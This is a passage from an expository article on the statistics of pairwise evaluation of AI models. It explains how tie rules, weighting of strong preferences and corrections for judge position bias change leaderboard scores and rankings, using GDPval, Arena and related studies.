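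A score of 50 percent also doesn't indicate equality under two of the rules. Two equally good competitors with a tie rate of t percent each score 50 percent under half credit, but 50 + t/2 under wins or ties and 50 − t/2 under wins only. With 21.1 percent ties, equality means about 60.6 percent wins or ties, or 39.4 percent clear wins. GPT-5.2 Thinking is a little over 10 points above equality under each of these three rules, and about 13 points above it if the evaluator drops the ties. The 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* refers to a "50% parity line" and gives the top model's score as roughly 74 percent wins plus ties. If a reader applies that line to wins plus ties, a model with 35 percent wins, 20 percent ties and 45 percent losses would pass, even though experts preferred the human's work more often than the model's.

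The tie rule strongly affects how fast the models seem to improve. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the score rises by 32.1 points counting wins and ties, but by only 14.3 counting clear wins alone. More than half of the 32.1-point gain comes from ties, which rose from 3.3 to 21.1 percent.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't define "no ties". Dropping the ties wouldn't produce the reported figures, since it would give GPT-5.2 Thinking 63.1 percent instead of 61.0. Half credit comes closer, but is still off by more than half a point for both GPT-5.2 models, too much for rounding. The other two rows are labeled "ties allowed", so "no ties" may mean that graders also had to pick a winner. If that guess is right, they picked GPT-5.2 Thinking in about 53 percent of the comparisons they would otherwise have called ties, GPT-5.2 Pro in 54 percent and GPT-5 in roughly half. That would be good evidence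 for half credit, because experts who had called two pieces of work equal would have split almost evenly when forced to choose.

The GDPval leaderboard has both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the public results. Epoch's default chart shows the win rate, while OpenAI's headline uses wins plus ties, so readers may see either figure for the same model.

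Recent tables have moved to ratings, which don't show how ties were counted. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo scores for a successor test, GDPval-AA v2, with 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but no shares of wins or ties. In a later version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the ordinary Elo scale, a ten-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51.4 percent. Without the tie rates, a reader can't check whether a lead that small would remain if ties were counted differently.

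Counting wins or ties is sensible for the question that *Joules-to-GDP* asks, since a model's spreadsheet that is as good as the expert's is presumably worth as much. *Joules-to-GDP* gives no value to a loss and calls this choice conservative. It may be very conservative, because many of GPT-5's losses were still usable work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". For a firm deciding whether to replace a supplier it is happy with, a tie is no reason to change, so wins only is the more relevant score.

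### How ratings handle ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, since its two win probabilities add up to 1. Arena's solution is half credit. Before fitting the scores, the evaluator replaces the number of times model i beat model j with

wins of i over j + (ties between i and j)/2

and then fits the model as usual. Elo's usual score of 0.5 for a tie has the same effect. In the earlier Elo example, where A was rated 100 points above B, a tie costs A about 4.5 points and gives them to B. Each tie pulls the two ratings together.

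Half credit yields a score but can't predict how often two models will tie. Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model can. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge needs to perceive a difference of at least η before naming a winner:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j − η)))

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting both win probabilities from 1. Davidson's version of 1970 gives ties a term of their own, with a parameter ν that sets how common they are:

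P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / D

P(tie) = ν exp((s_i + s_j)/2) / D

D = exp(s_i) + exp(s_j) + ν exp((s_i + s_j)/2)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind the Rao-Kupper and Davidson methods in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Rao and Kupper treat a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice. Davidson started from the psychologist Duncan Luce's principle that the ratio of i's wins to j's wins should depend only on their two strengths. He then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. In both methods, ties are most common between equals and become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

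The methods give somewhat different ratings for the same 59 wins, 10 ties and 31 losses:

| Method | Gap between A and B | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, half credit | 0.575 | 100 |
| Rao–Kupper (η = 0.218) | 0.582 | 101 |
| Davidson (ν = 0.234) | 0.644 | 112 |
| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 0.644 | 112 |

Dropping ties gives a wider gap between two models than counting each tie as half a win, and the difference grows with the share of ties. With 40 wins, 35 ties and 25 losses, the gap is 52 Elo points with half credit and 82 with the ties dropped. The wider scale doesn't change the order of the models, but a reader comparing gaps from two leaderboards needs to know how each one treats ties.

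Half credit and Davidson's formula are more alike than the last table suggests. In both, the verdicts affect the scores only through each model's total of wins plus half its ties, and the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted total equal its actual total. If every pair of models has met equally often, both methods rank the models by half-credit win rate. Their rankings can differ only when some pairs have met more often than others, as on Arena.

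### What a tie says about two models

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 variants of these methods on 1,374,996 Arena comparisons between 129 models. Ties made up 20.4 percent of the comparisons. The variants included Bradley–Terry with half credit for ties, Bradley–Terry without the ties, and several forms of Rao–Kupper and Davidson.

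The two tie models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, predicted ties poorly when they used a single tie parameter for all pairs. Their errors in the number of ties per pair were 103.5 and 109.8 votes respectively, measured as root-mean-square error, which weights large misses heavily. The researchers then gave each chatbot its own set of tie parameters, so that some pairs could tie more often than the gap in their scores would suggest. With 20 parameters per chatbot, the errors fell to 16.8 and 17.2 votes.

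Some of that improvement was overfitting. Ameli and colleagues fitted Rao–Kupper to 90 percent of the data and predicted the rest. The error was 67.4 votes with one tie parameter, 32.1 with ten per chatbot and 66.4 with 20 per chatbot. The largest version had 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs, and on new data it was hardly better than the simplest. But the version with ten per chatbot halved the error, which is good evidence that pairs differ in how readily they tie.

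In OpenAI's GDPval results, too, the size of the gap between models and human experts doesn't explain how often they tied. GPT-5.2 Thinking won 1.71 comparisons with experts for every one it lost, and GPT-5 lost 1.72 for every one it won, so GPT-5.2 was about as far above the experts as GPT-5 was below them. Under either formula with one tie parameter, the two models should have tied with the experts about equally often, but GPT-5.2 tied in 21.1 percent of comparisons and GPT-5 in 3.3 percent. OpenAI may have changed the grading between the two evaluations, or GPT-5.2's work may have looked more like an expert's.

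A better account of ties barely changed the ranking. Across all 30 variants, Kendall's tau between any two rankings was at least 0.96. The models at the top kept their places, while those lower down moved more. Allowing for correlations between chatbots' results affected the order more than the treatment of ties did. This is the most direct evidence that, on Arena, choosing between half credit and dropping ties seldom decides which model ranks higher, but it doesn't settle the order of today's leaders. The 129 models form 8,256 pairs, and about 165 of those can change order at a tau of 0.96. The top ten form only 45 pairs, and their scores are now very close. The 30 variants also didn't include "wins only" or "wins or ties", the two rules whose results differed most in the translation contest.

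In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a tie is evidence about the two models. They suspected that ties depend mostly on the prompt. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both answer correctly.

The researchers used three public sets of Arena votes, with 106,000 comparisons for text, 24,000 for search and 30,000 for images. Ties made up 30 to 40 percent of each set, compared with 20.4 percent in Ameli's data, possibly because the two teams counted "both are bad" votes differently. The researchers tested four rating systems: Elo, an online form of Bradley–Terry, and the related systems Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. With each one, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted the ties but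 did not update the ratings after them.

Skipping those updates improved accuracy by a relative 0.5 to 3.0 percent, averaged over the three datasets. The absolute gains were small. The largest was for Elo on the image data, where accuracy rose from 42.8 to 45.1 percent. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer votes.

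Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the models' ratings had little influence. Ties were less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96.

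The finding about easy prompts supports their view, but the finding about rating gaps is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose equally strong models tie 35 percent of the time. Davidson's formula then predicts 34 percent ties at a gap of 100 Elo points and about 32 percent at 200, which is 0.9 times the rate for equally strong models. Rao–Kupper predicts 33 and 26 percent. If most of the gaps in the data were under 200 points, Davidson's formula would predict a nearly flat pattern.

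If many ties come from easy prompts, half credit makes the gap between two models depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose A beats B 80 percent of the time on hard prompts, and the two always tie on easy ones. When half the prompts are easy, A's half-credit score is 65 percent, a gap of about 108 Elo points. When four-fifths are easy, the score falls to 56 percent, a gap of about 42 points. Dropping the ties gives 80 percent and about 241 points in both cases. Dropping ties is better for measuring which model is more capable, while half credit is more informative about how often a typical user would notice the difference.

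Skipping ties can improve predictions without changing the ranking, because ties no longer pull ratings together and the gaps between models can widen. Tang and colleagues report accuracy but not changes in rank, so their results don't show that skipping ties reorders models. The firm evidence that a tie rule can change a ranking still comes from Bojar's translation systems, some of which tied far more often than others. To find out whether an AI leaderboard has the same problem, an evaluator can start by checking how much tie rates vary between models.

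An evaluator may record a tie that no judge declared, either because two numerical scores differ by less than a chosen amount or because a model judge gave conflicting verdicts when the answers switched places. These ties are even weaker evidence about whether the models are equal.

### "Both bad" and "both good"

Giving each model half credit for a tie scores two excellent answers the same as two useless ones. If an evaluator counts a "both are bad" vote as an ordinary tie, B gains 4.5 Elo points from a tie with A whether both answers are good or both are bad.

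A leaderboard that counts shared failures as ordinary ties can't show whether its top models are good enough to use. There is still an argument for counting them this way, because a rating describes how models compare with one another, and a shared failure doesn't favour either model. The prompt may also have been impossible, such as a request for next week's lottery numbers, in which case the vote gives no information about the models.

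In safety tests, omitting ties can hide most of the important information. Suppose a new model and an old one each answer 1,000 adversarial prompts, and a judge labels each answer safe or harmful. The new model wins on a prompt if its answer is safe and the old model's is harmful.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model is safe | 5% | 5% |
| Only the old model is safe | 3% | 3% |
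| Both safe | 90% | 2% |
| Both harmful | 2% | 90% |
| New model's half-credit score | 51% | 51% |
| New model's attack success rate | 5% | 93% |

The half-credit score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the models' attack success rates. Let b be the share of prompts on which both answers are harmful. The new model's attack success rate is l + b and the old model's is w + b, so the old model's rate minus the new model's is w − l, whatever b is. The half-credit score is 1/2 + (w − l)/2. It therefore shows which model is safer and by how much, but not whether either model meets a safety threshold.

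Counting only wins can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose models X and Y are each compared with the same anchor on the same 100 prompts, and the anchor gives 30 harmful answers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only this model is safe | 20 | 25 |
| Both safe | 65 | 58 |
| Both harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Only the anchor is safe | 5 | 12 |
| Wins only | 20% | 25% |
| Half credit | 57.5% | 56.5% |
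| Harmful answers | 15 | 17 |

Y has more wins than X, but it also gives more harmful answers. It corrects more of the anchor's failures and adds more failures of its own, but a wins-only score ignores the added failures. An evaluator who wants to measure the absolute level of safety should count a tie as 1 when both answers are safe and 0 when both are harmful. X then scores 85 percent and Y 83 percent, which are their shares of safe answers.

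A Bradley–Terry fit can't use that rule directly, because each comparison in it has one win to assign or split. An evaluator could add an imaginary competitor called "acceptable", which beats both models when both answers are bad and loses to both when both are good. This gives the table a fixed reference point. It works only if the judge also says whether each winning answer is acceptable, because a model can win with a bad answer.

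The judge also needs to know what "bad" means. If both models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, a safety reviewer will record that both did well, but a visitor who wanted the instructions may press "both are bad". An evaluator who reuses public votes to compare safety could then count two safe refusals as a shared failure.

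## Deciding whether the size of a preference counts

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts and finds A slightly better on 60 and B much better on the other 40. The evaluator can score these verdicts in at least three reasonable ways.

| Rule | A's credit for each slight win | A's credit for each strong loss | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every win counts the same | 1 | 0 | 60% |
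| Win shares of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 45% |
| Slight wins become ties, with half credit | 0.5 | 0 | 30% |

A wins under the first rule and loses under the other two. If the evaluator dropped the ties in the last row instead of splitting them, A's score would be zero.

The three rules differ in k, the number of slight wins that a strong win is worth. A ranks ahead when S is greater than k × T, where S is A's lead among the slight verdicts (A's slight wins minus B's) and T is B's lead among the strong ones. Here S is 60 and T is 40, so the order changes at k = 1.5. Plain counting sets k to 1. Win shares set it to 2, because a strong win is worth 0.5 more than a tie and a slight win is worth 0.25 more. Turning slight wins into ties makes k infinite.

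If the same model leads among both the slight and the strong verdicts, no choice of k can reverse the order. An evaluator can check this by counting the two kinds of verdict separately.

### How benchmarks weight strong verdicts

Visitors to Arena can't say how much better an answer is, so this choice mostly concerns tests with model judges. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of three baseline models. A model earned +1 for a much better answer, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one and −1 for a much worse one. A reward of r on this scale equals a win share of (1 + r)/2. In the invented example, A's average reward is −0.10, which equals a win share of 45 percent.

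A more recent arena gives strong verdicts the same relative weight. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence, such as server logs from an unexplained failure. They converted five-level verdicts into win shares of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

Arena-Hard-Auto also has a five-point scale. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues explain that they penalize large losses more heavily to separate models better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) keeps the five-point scale and has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders.

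But other users of Arena-Hard-Auto score its verdicts differently. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training models on preferences, reports a win rate with half credit for ties and uses the five labels only to show how decisive the judge was. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* database puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, as would result from averaging two evenly spaced five-level verdicts. In the invented example, A would score 60 percent by the first method and 45 percent by the second, and both numbers could appear under the name Arena-Hard.

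Real leaderboards rarely make it possible to isolate the effect of the weights. In the results of Zhong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.3 rating points but trails it in win rate, 71.3 to 71.4 percent. Five of the 120 pairs of entries are in a different order by rating than by win rate. The weights may be responsible, but so may the averaging. The rating is a plain average over six subject areas, while the win rate covers all matchups, and some areas have more than twice as many cases as others.

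Spacing the win shares evenly is a convention. With the shares above, a model that is slightly better on every prompt scores 75 percent, and so does a model that is much better on three-quarters of the prompts and much worse on the rest. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would probably prefer the first model.

The size of a preference also depends on the judge. *RankJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of conversations, one good and one flawed, and had them rate each conversation separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the good ones more than four points higher on average, while the gap was under one point for the three weakest judges. If a gap of two points or more counted as "much better", some judges would therefore give that verdict far more often than others.

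Giving strong preferences extra weight also increases the effect of a judge's worst errors. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that when two answers are about equally good, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge's verdict will change between runs, and these changes average out. When one answer is much better, a changed verdict is strong evidence of a real error. In a test of 100 prompts scored with win shares, reversing a "much better" verdict moves the result by one percentage point, and reversing a "slightly better" one moves it by half a point.

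### Averages and win counts

The same choice arises when a metric or judge gives each answer a numerical score. An evaluator can average each system's scores, which takes the size of the differences into account, or count how often each system scores higher, which ignores it. Suppose system A scores 0.70 and system B scores 0.69 on each of nine prompts, and A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.90 on a tenth. A wins nine of the ten comparisons, but B has the higher average, 0.711 to 0.680.

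*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) ranked systems by mean, median and Bradley–Terry score in 296 evaluation setups from machine translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue, with 18 automatic metrics. It found that the choice of method changed the best system in about 30 percent of setups overall. The results for each pair of methods were as follows.

| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Different best system | Different top three |
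|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

With two systems, the Bradley–Terry winner is the one that scores higher on more test items, so it depends on the median difference between their scores, while the winner by mean score depends on the average difference. The methods agreed more on larger test sets, but the disagreement between Bradley–Terry and the mean levelled off instead of disappearing, as one would expect if they follow different conventions.

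These systems predate today's chatbots, and many of the metrics, such as BLEU, mainly count words shared with a reference text. In a more recent example, WildBench, the same judge model compared answers in pairs and also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3 Opus by 27.8 to 20.1 on pairwise reward but lost by 55.7 to 63.1 on the rescaled average score. This example is less clean because the judge answered a different question for each measure, so the data changed along with the rule.

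Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry. They argue that a few extreme scores can distort a mean, and that anyone who trusts the mean over Bradley–Terry must believe that the better system does worse on most test items. If a few hard items matter more than the rest, they say, the evaluator should build a test set made up mostly of such items. In their simulations, the mean recovered the true order less well when they added outliers, which supports their recommendation. But the simulations assume that outliers carry no information about which system is better.

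That assumption suits a translation metric that occasionally gives a wrong score. It's harder to defend in a safety test, where the outliers may be the failures the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a judge rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. A new model's answers are one point less harmful than an old model's on 970 prompts and 60 points more harmful on 30. The new model wins 97 percent of the comparisons, equivalent to a lead of about 604 Elo points, even though its answers are 0.83 points more harmful on average.

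Filling the test set with hard prompts only partly solves this. An evaluator often doesn't know in advance which prompts will cause a severe failure, and a test made mostly of such prompts can't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. In a win count, a mildly worse answer and a catastrophic one would still each be one loss.

The mean also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the severity scale. If the 30 failures were 30 points worse instead of 60, the new model would have the lower average harm, by 0.07 points. An evaluator who averages severity therefore has to justify the scale. Publishing the count of severe failures next to the win rate partly avoids this problem, since 30 such failures in 1,000 answers may be unacceptable whichever model scores better.

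Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how pairwise rankings respond to rare, large errors. They added long random strings to 5 percent of the outputs of six text-generation systems, then ranked the damaged versions alongside the originals. The damaged version of one system, MICE, ranked below all six originals by average edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn an output into the reference text), but still above three of them by Bradley–Terry score.

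Levtsov and Ustalov see a benefit in this, because pairwise comparison can identify a promising system even when a few bad outputs lower its average score. A developer who can fix those outputs may well agree. They also find pairwise comparison useful for open-ended text, where quality is hard to express as a number. Where a clear measure exists, they found that averages gave more reliable overall rankings and generally needed less data. When rare errors matter, they recommend filtering out extreme cases or using several metrics, but only the second would work in a safety test.

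### Treating small differences as ties

Counting only the sign can also give tiny differences too much influence. Levtsov and Ustalov compared nine programs that detect toxic comments. Each program gives a comment a number between 0 and 1, and the program closer to the correct label wins the comparison. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy, 75.4 percent, but came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. It outputs only 0 or 1, so its error is zero whenever it's right, and it beats a program that also classifies the comment correctly but outputs 0.99 instead of 1.

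When the researchers rounded every output to 0 or 1, 88 percent of the comparisons became ties and XGBoost fell to last place. The Spearman correlation between the Bradley–Terry scores and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93. But a similar step lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69 on a test that sorts reviews into five levels of sentiment, so discarding small differences can remove either an artefact or useful information.

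Ties also make a ranking less certain. If a share t of comparisons become ties at random and each tie counts as half a win, the expected lead is multiplied by 1 − t, but the noise is multiplied only by √(1 − t). The evaluator then needs about 1/(1 − t) times as many comparisons, or twice as many with 50 percent ties and over eight times as many with 88 percent. Levtsov and Ustalov found that Bradley–Terry rankings needed many more comparisons to settle when ties were common. In one simulation with text-generation systems, the correlation with the ranking by averages was still 0.8 when half the results were ties. They caution that this depends on how close the systems are and how many comparisons there are.

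To counter judges' preference for long answers, WildBench turns a slight win into a tie only when the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. Lin and colleagues tried K at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, as well as no limit, and chose 500 because it agreed best with Arena's human ratings. The improvement was very small. Across 14 models, the Pearson correlation with Arena rose from 0.973 to 0.976, and Kendall's tau was 0.912 with or without the rule. In both cases, four of the 91 pairs of models were in the opposite order to Arena's.

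A better-studied way of choosing a threshold comes from research on translation metrics, programs that score translations automatically. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined how researchers decide which metric agrees best with human experts. The usual measure is some version of Kendall's tau, and the versions treat ties differently. Let C be the number of pairs of translations that the metric and the experts put in the same order, and D the number in opposite orders. T_m counts pairs that only the metric ties, T_h those that only the experts tie, and T_both those that both tie. Two versions used in the yearly translation contests are

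τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

τ_10 = (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m)

Neither rewards a metric for recognizing that two translations are equally good. The second leaves out every pair that the experts tied and counts a metric's tie on any other pair as an error. In the 2022 data, the experts tied 53 percent of the English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation had a mistake. MaTESe, a metric that often ties, scored −0.459 on τ_10. It would have scored about 0.15 if it had broken its ties at random.

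In the first version, the organizers calculated τ_b separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. If a metric gives all the translations of a sentence the same score, τ_b is undefined (zero divided by zero), and that sentence is left out of the average. Giving tied scores to all the translations of hard sentences can therefore raise a metric's result. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by sorting Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, which raised its correlation by a large margin.

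Something similar had affected the actual ranking. MaTESe ranked above Metric-X, but its result covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X did better, 0.296 to 0.281.

Deutsch and colleagues propose counting the share of pairs that the metric gets right, including ties:

accuracy = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_both)

This would put metrics that almost never produce equal scores at a disadvantage, so the paper adds a step called tie calibration. It tries each possible threshold, treats score differences below it as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The best threshold was 0.04 for Metric-X and 4 points for GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score. The ranks of some metrics changed dramatically.

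| Metric | Rank by τ_b | Rank by τ_10 | Rank by accuracy after tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The new measure is fairer, but its scores should be compared with a baseline. On this data, a dummy metric that calls every pair a tie is 53.4 percent accurate, while Metric-X, the best real metric, is only 60.5 percent accurate.

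A threshold may also fail on new data. Deutsch and colleagues chose a threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 on 2021 data and applied it to 2022 data, then did the reverse. This worked almost as well for English–German but carried over poorly for Chinese–English, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23 to 41 percent. The researchers argue that choosing the threshold on the test data is still fair, since every metric gets its own best threshold. That argument doesn't apply to ranking AI models, where an evaluator who tries every threshold could pick one that favours a particular model. It's safer to set the threshold beforehand, using human verdicts on similar prompts.

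With a threshold, two answers can also tie with a third without tying with each other. If answers score 1, 2 and 3 and any difference up to 1 is a tie, the first and third both tie with the second, but the third beats the first. Rounding the scores, as in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, avoids this, but it can make a larger difference a tie and a smaller one a win. With three decimals, 0.0136 and 0.0144 both round to 0.014 and tie, while 0.0146 rounds to 0.015 and beats 0.0144.

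### Keeping the judge's probability

An evaluator can avoid a cutoff altogether by giving each model a fraction of a win that depends on how clear the preference is. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested this on Arena comparisons among 55 models, with eight language models as judges. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the researchers averaged the differences into one number, s. The usual method records a win for whichever model s favours, so it treats a 9–8 result like an 8–2 result. They replaced the win with a probability:

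P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

The value of β comes from human votes on the same comparisons, excluding votes that involve the model under test. For one judge, β was 0.50, so a one-point advantage counts as 62 percent of a win and a six-point advantage as 95 percent.

Hard verdicts widen the rating gaps between models. If a judge prefers A by one point on every prompt, A wins every comparison, and no finite Bradley–Terry gap fits the data. Using probabilities instead gives A a lead of about 87 Elo points. In the experiment, switching from hard verdicts to probabilities reduced the average error in predicting a model's human Elo rating from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the error fell for all eight judges. The order of the models hardly changed, and the Spearman correlation with the human ranking moved by at most 0.012.

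This is the best recent evidence that ignoring the size of preferences distorts the gaps between models much more than their order. But the models it covers vary widely in strength, so it doesn't rule out changes in order among a few closely matched top models.

Kargi and Salinas also give a reason not to turn narrow wins into ties. In comparisons between two models from the top quarter, the median score difference was only about 0.61 points, so a one-point threshold would make more than half of those comparisons ties. A small but consistent preference between two strong models still helps to rank them.

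Their data also suggests a way to weight strong verdicts. Where both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed 53 percent of the time when the score difference was small and 85 percent when it was above four points. If "slightly better" and "much better" in the invented example were that reliable, people would prefer A on about 53 percent of its 60 slight wins and 15 percent of its 40 strong losses, so A's expected score would be 38 percent. By this measure, a strong verdict counts as much as about 12 slight ones, far above the break-even value of 1.5. But these weights reflect how likely people are to agree with the judge, not how much the difference matters, and a judge may be surer about a spelling mistake than about a dangerous dose.

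Some evaluators take probabilities directly from the judge model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has the judge rate answers from 1 to 5, then averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60 percent to a 4 and 40 percent to a 5, the answer scores 4.4. Two answers that would both have received a 4 can then have different scores.

Raw probabilities of this kind can be badly overconfident. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two search results was more relevant, then swapped the results and asked again. The models' average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts. In about 75 percent of the pairs where the verdict flipped after the swap, confidence was above 0.95 both times. In those cases, an evaluator who asked only once would record a near-certain win for one side, while averaging the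 two answers would give each side about half a win.

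## Correcting for the order in which answers are shown

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. To measure this position bias, an evaluator shows the judge every pair twice, once with A first and once with B first. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it has picked A once and B once, so its verdict depends on the order.

A changed verdict isn't proof of bias, because a judge that guesses on close calls will also contradict itself. But guesses should land on the first answer twice about as often as on the second answer twice. A simple measure of the imbalance, taken over both orders, is

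D = (share of verdicts for the first answer) − (share of verdicts for the second answer)

D is 1 for a judge that always picks the first answer, −1 for one that always picks the second, and 0 for one that favors neither position. Because each answer appears equally often in each position, a difference in quality can't create an imbalance, but it can hide one, since even a biased judge will prefer a good answer to gibberish in either order. Researchers therefore usually estimate how a judge would choose between two equally good answers.

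### How strongly current judges lean

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave three language models pairs of machine-written news summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second both times on 273 pairs and the first on 27, while the counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38. If these counts come from the 1,000 pairs used in the paper's main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same winner in both orders on at most 205.

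*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 18 judges on answers from 45 models to 990 questions. The table converts selected estimates from both papers into the chance that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer 50 percent of the time.

| Judge | Chance of picking the first answer | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | Zhang and colleagues |
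| Llama 4 Scout | 14% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | Zhang and colleagues |
| deepseek-chat | 47% | Liu and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 56% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59% | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 89% | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 97% | Liu and colleagues |

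The direction of the bias is hard to guess from a model's family. Llama 4 Scout strongly favours the second answer, while Llama 4 Maverick slightly favours the first. The strongest biases may also be larger than the table shows. When Zhang's team tested their method on a simulated judge with a bias coefficient of 2.0, the estimate was 1.40.

A larger dataset, from *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), supports the result for Claude Haiku 4.5. It contains over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks, with every pair shown in both orders. The judges' biases again differed in size and direction, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five judges whose verdicts changed most often on Chatbot Arena data. The closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in these tests are all small and cheap, so an evaluator who uses a larger judge has to measure its bias separately.

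### One comparison, corrected in different ways

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts in both orders. A wins 30 prompts in both orders and B wins 24 in both. On the other 46, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| What the evaluator does | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts A first | 76% | 24% |
| Always puts A second | 30% | 70% |
| Averages both orders | 53% | 47% |
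| Drops the 46 inconsistent pairs | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Calls them ties, counts wins or ties | 76% | 70% |
| Calls them ties, gives half credit | 53% | 47% |
| Calls them ties, counts wins only | 30% | 24% |
| Adds a position term to the Bradley–Terry model | 53.8% | 46.2% |

The correction that needs the fewest comparisons is to choose the order at random for each prompt and ask once. A then scores 53 percent on average, but the random ordering adds noise. With 100 prompts, this noise alone moves A's score by about 3.4 points in a typical run, and B finishes ahead about 15 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts of the same mix, it typically moves the score by only 0.3 points.

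The effect of order doesn't average out this way when one model is shown first more often than the other. If A comes first on only 40 percent of prompts, its expected score is 48.4 percent and B leads.

Averaging both orders gives each model one point for a consistent win and half a point for an inconsistent pair. This removes the noise from the coin flips but requires twice as many verdicts per prompt. With 200 verdicts each, the two methods are about equally precise. The standard error is 3.5 points for 200 prompts judged once in random order and 3.7 points for 100 prompts judged twice. Judging twice therefore makes most sense when new prompts or answers cost more than extra verdicts.

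Counting the inconsistent pairs as ties makes the result depend on how ties are scored. Half credit for each tie gives A the same 53 percent as averaging the two orders. Because all 46 inconsistent pairs went to the answer shown first, counting them as wins gives A the score it had when it always came first, and giving no credit for them gives the score it had when it always came second.

As with ordinary ties, the choice of rule can change the ranking of models that face the same opponent. The number of ties created by the order correction depends heavily on the judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would produce far more of them than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same answers.

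Dropping the inconsistent pairs leaves 54 prompts, and A wins 30 of them. This reduces the sample size. It also keeps only the prompts on which the judge found a clear difference, so the score no longer describes the whole test set.

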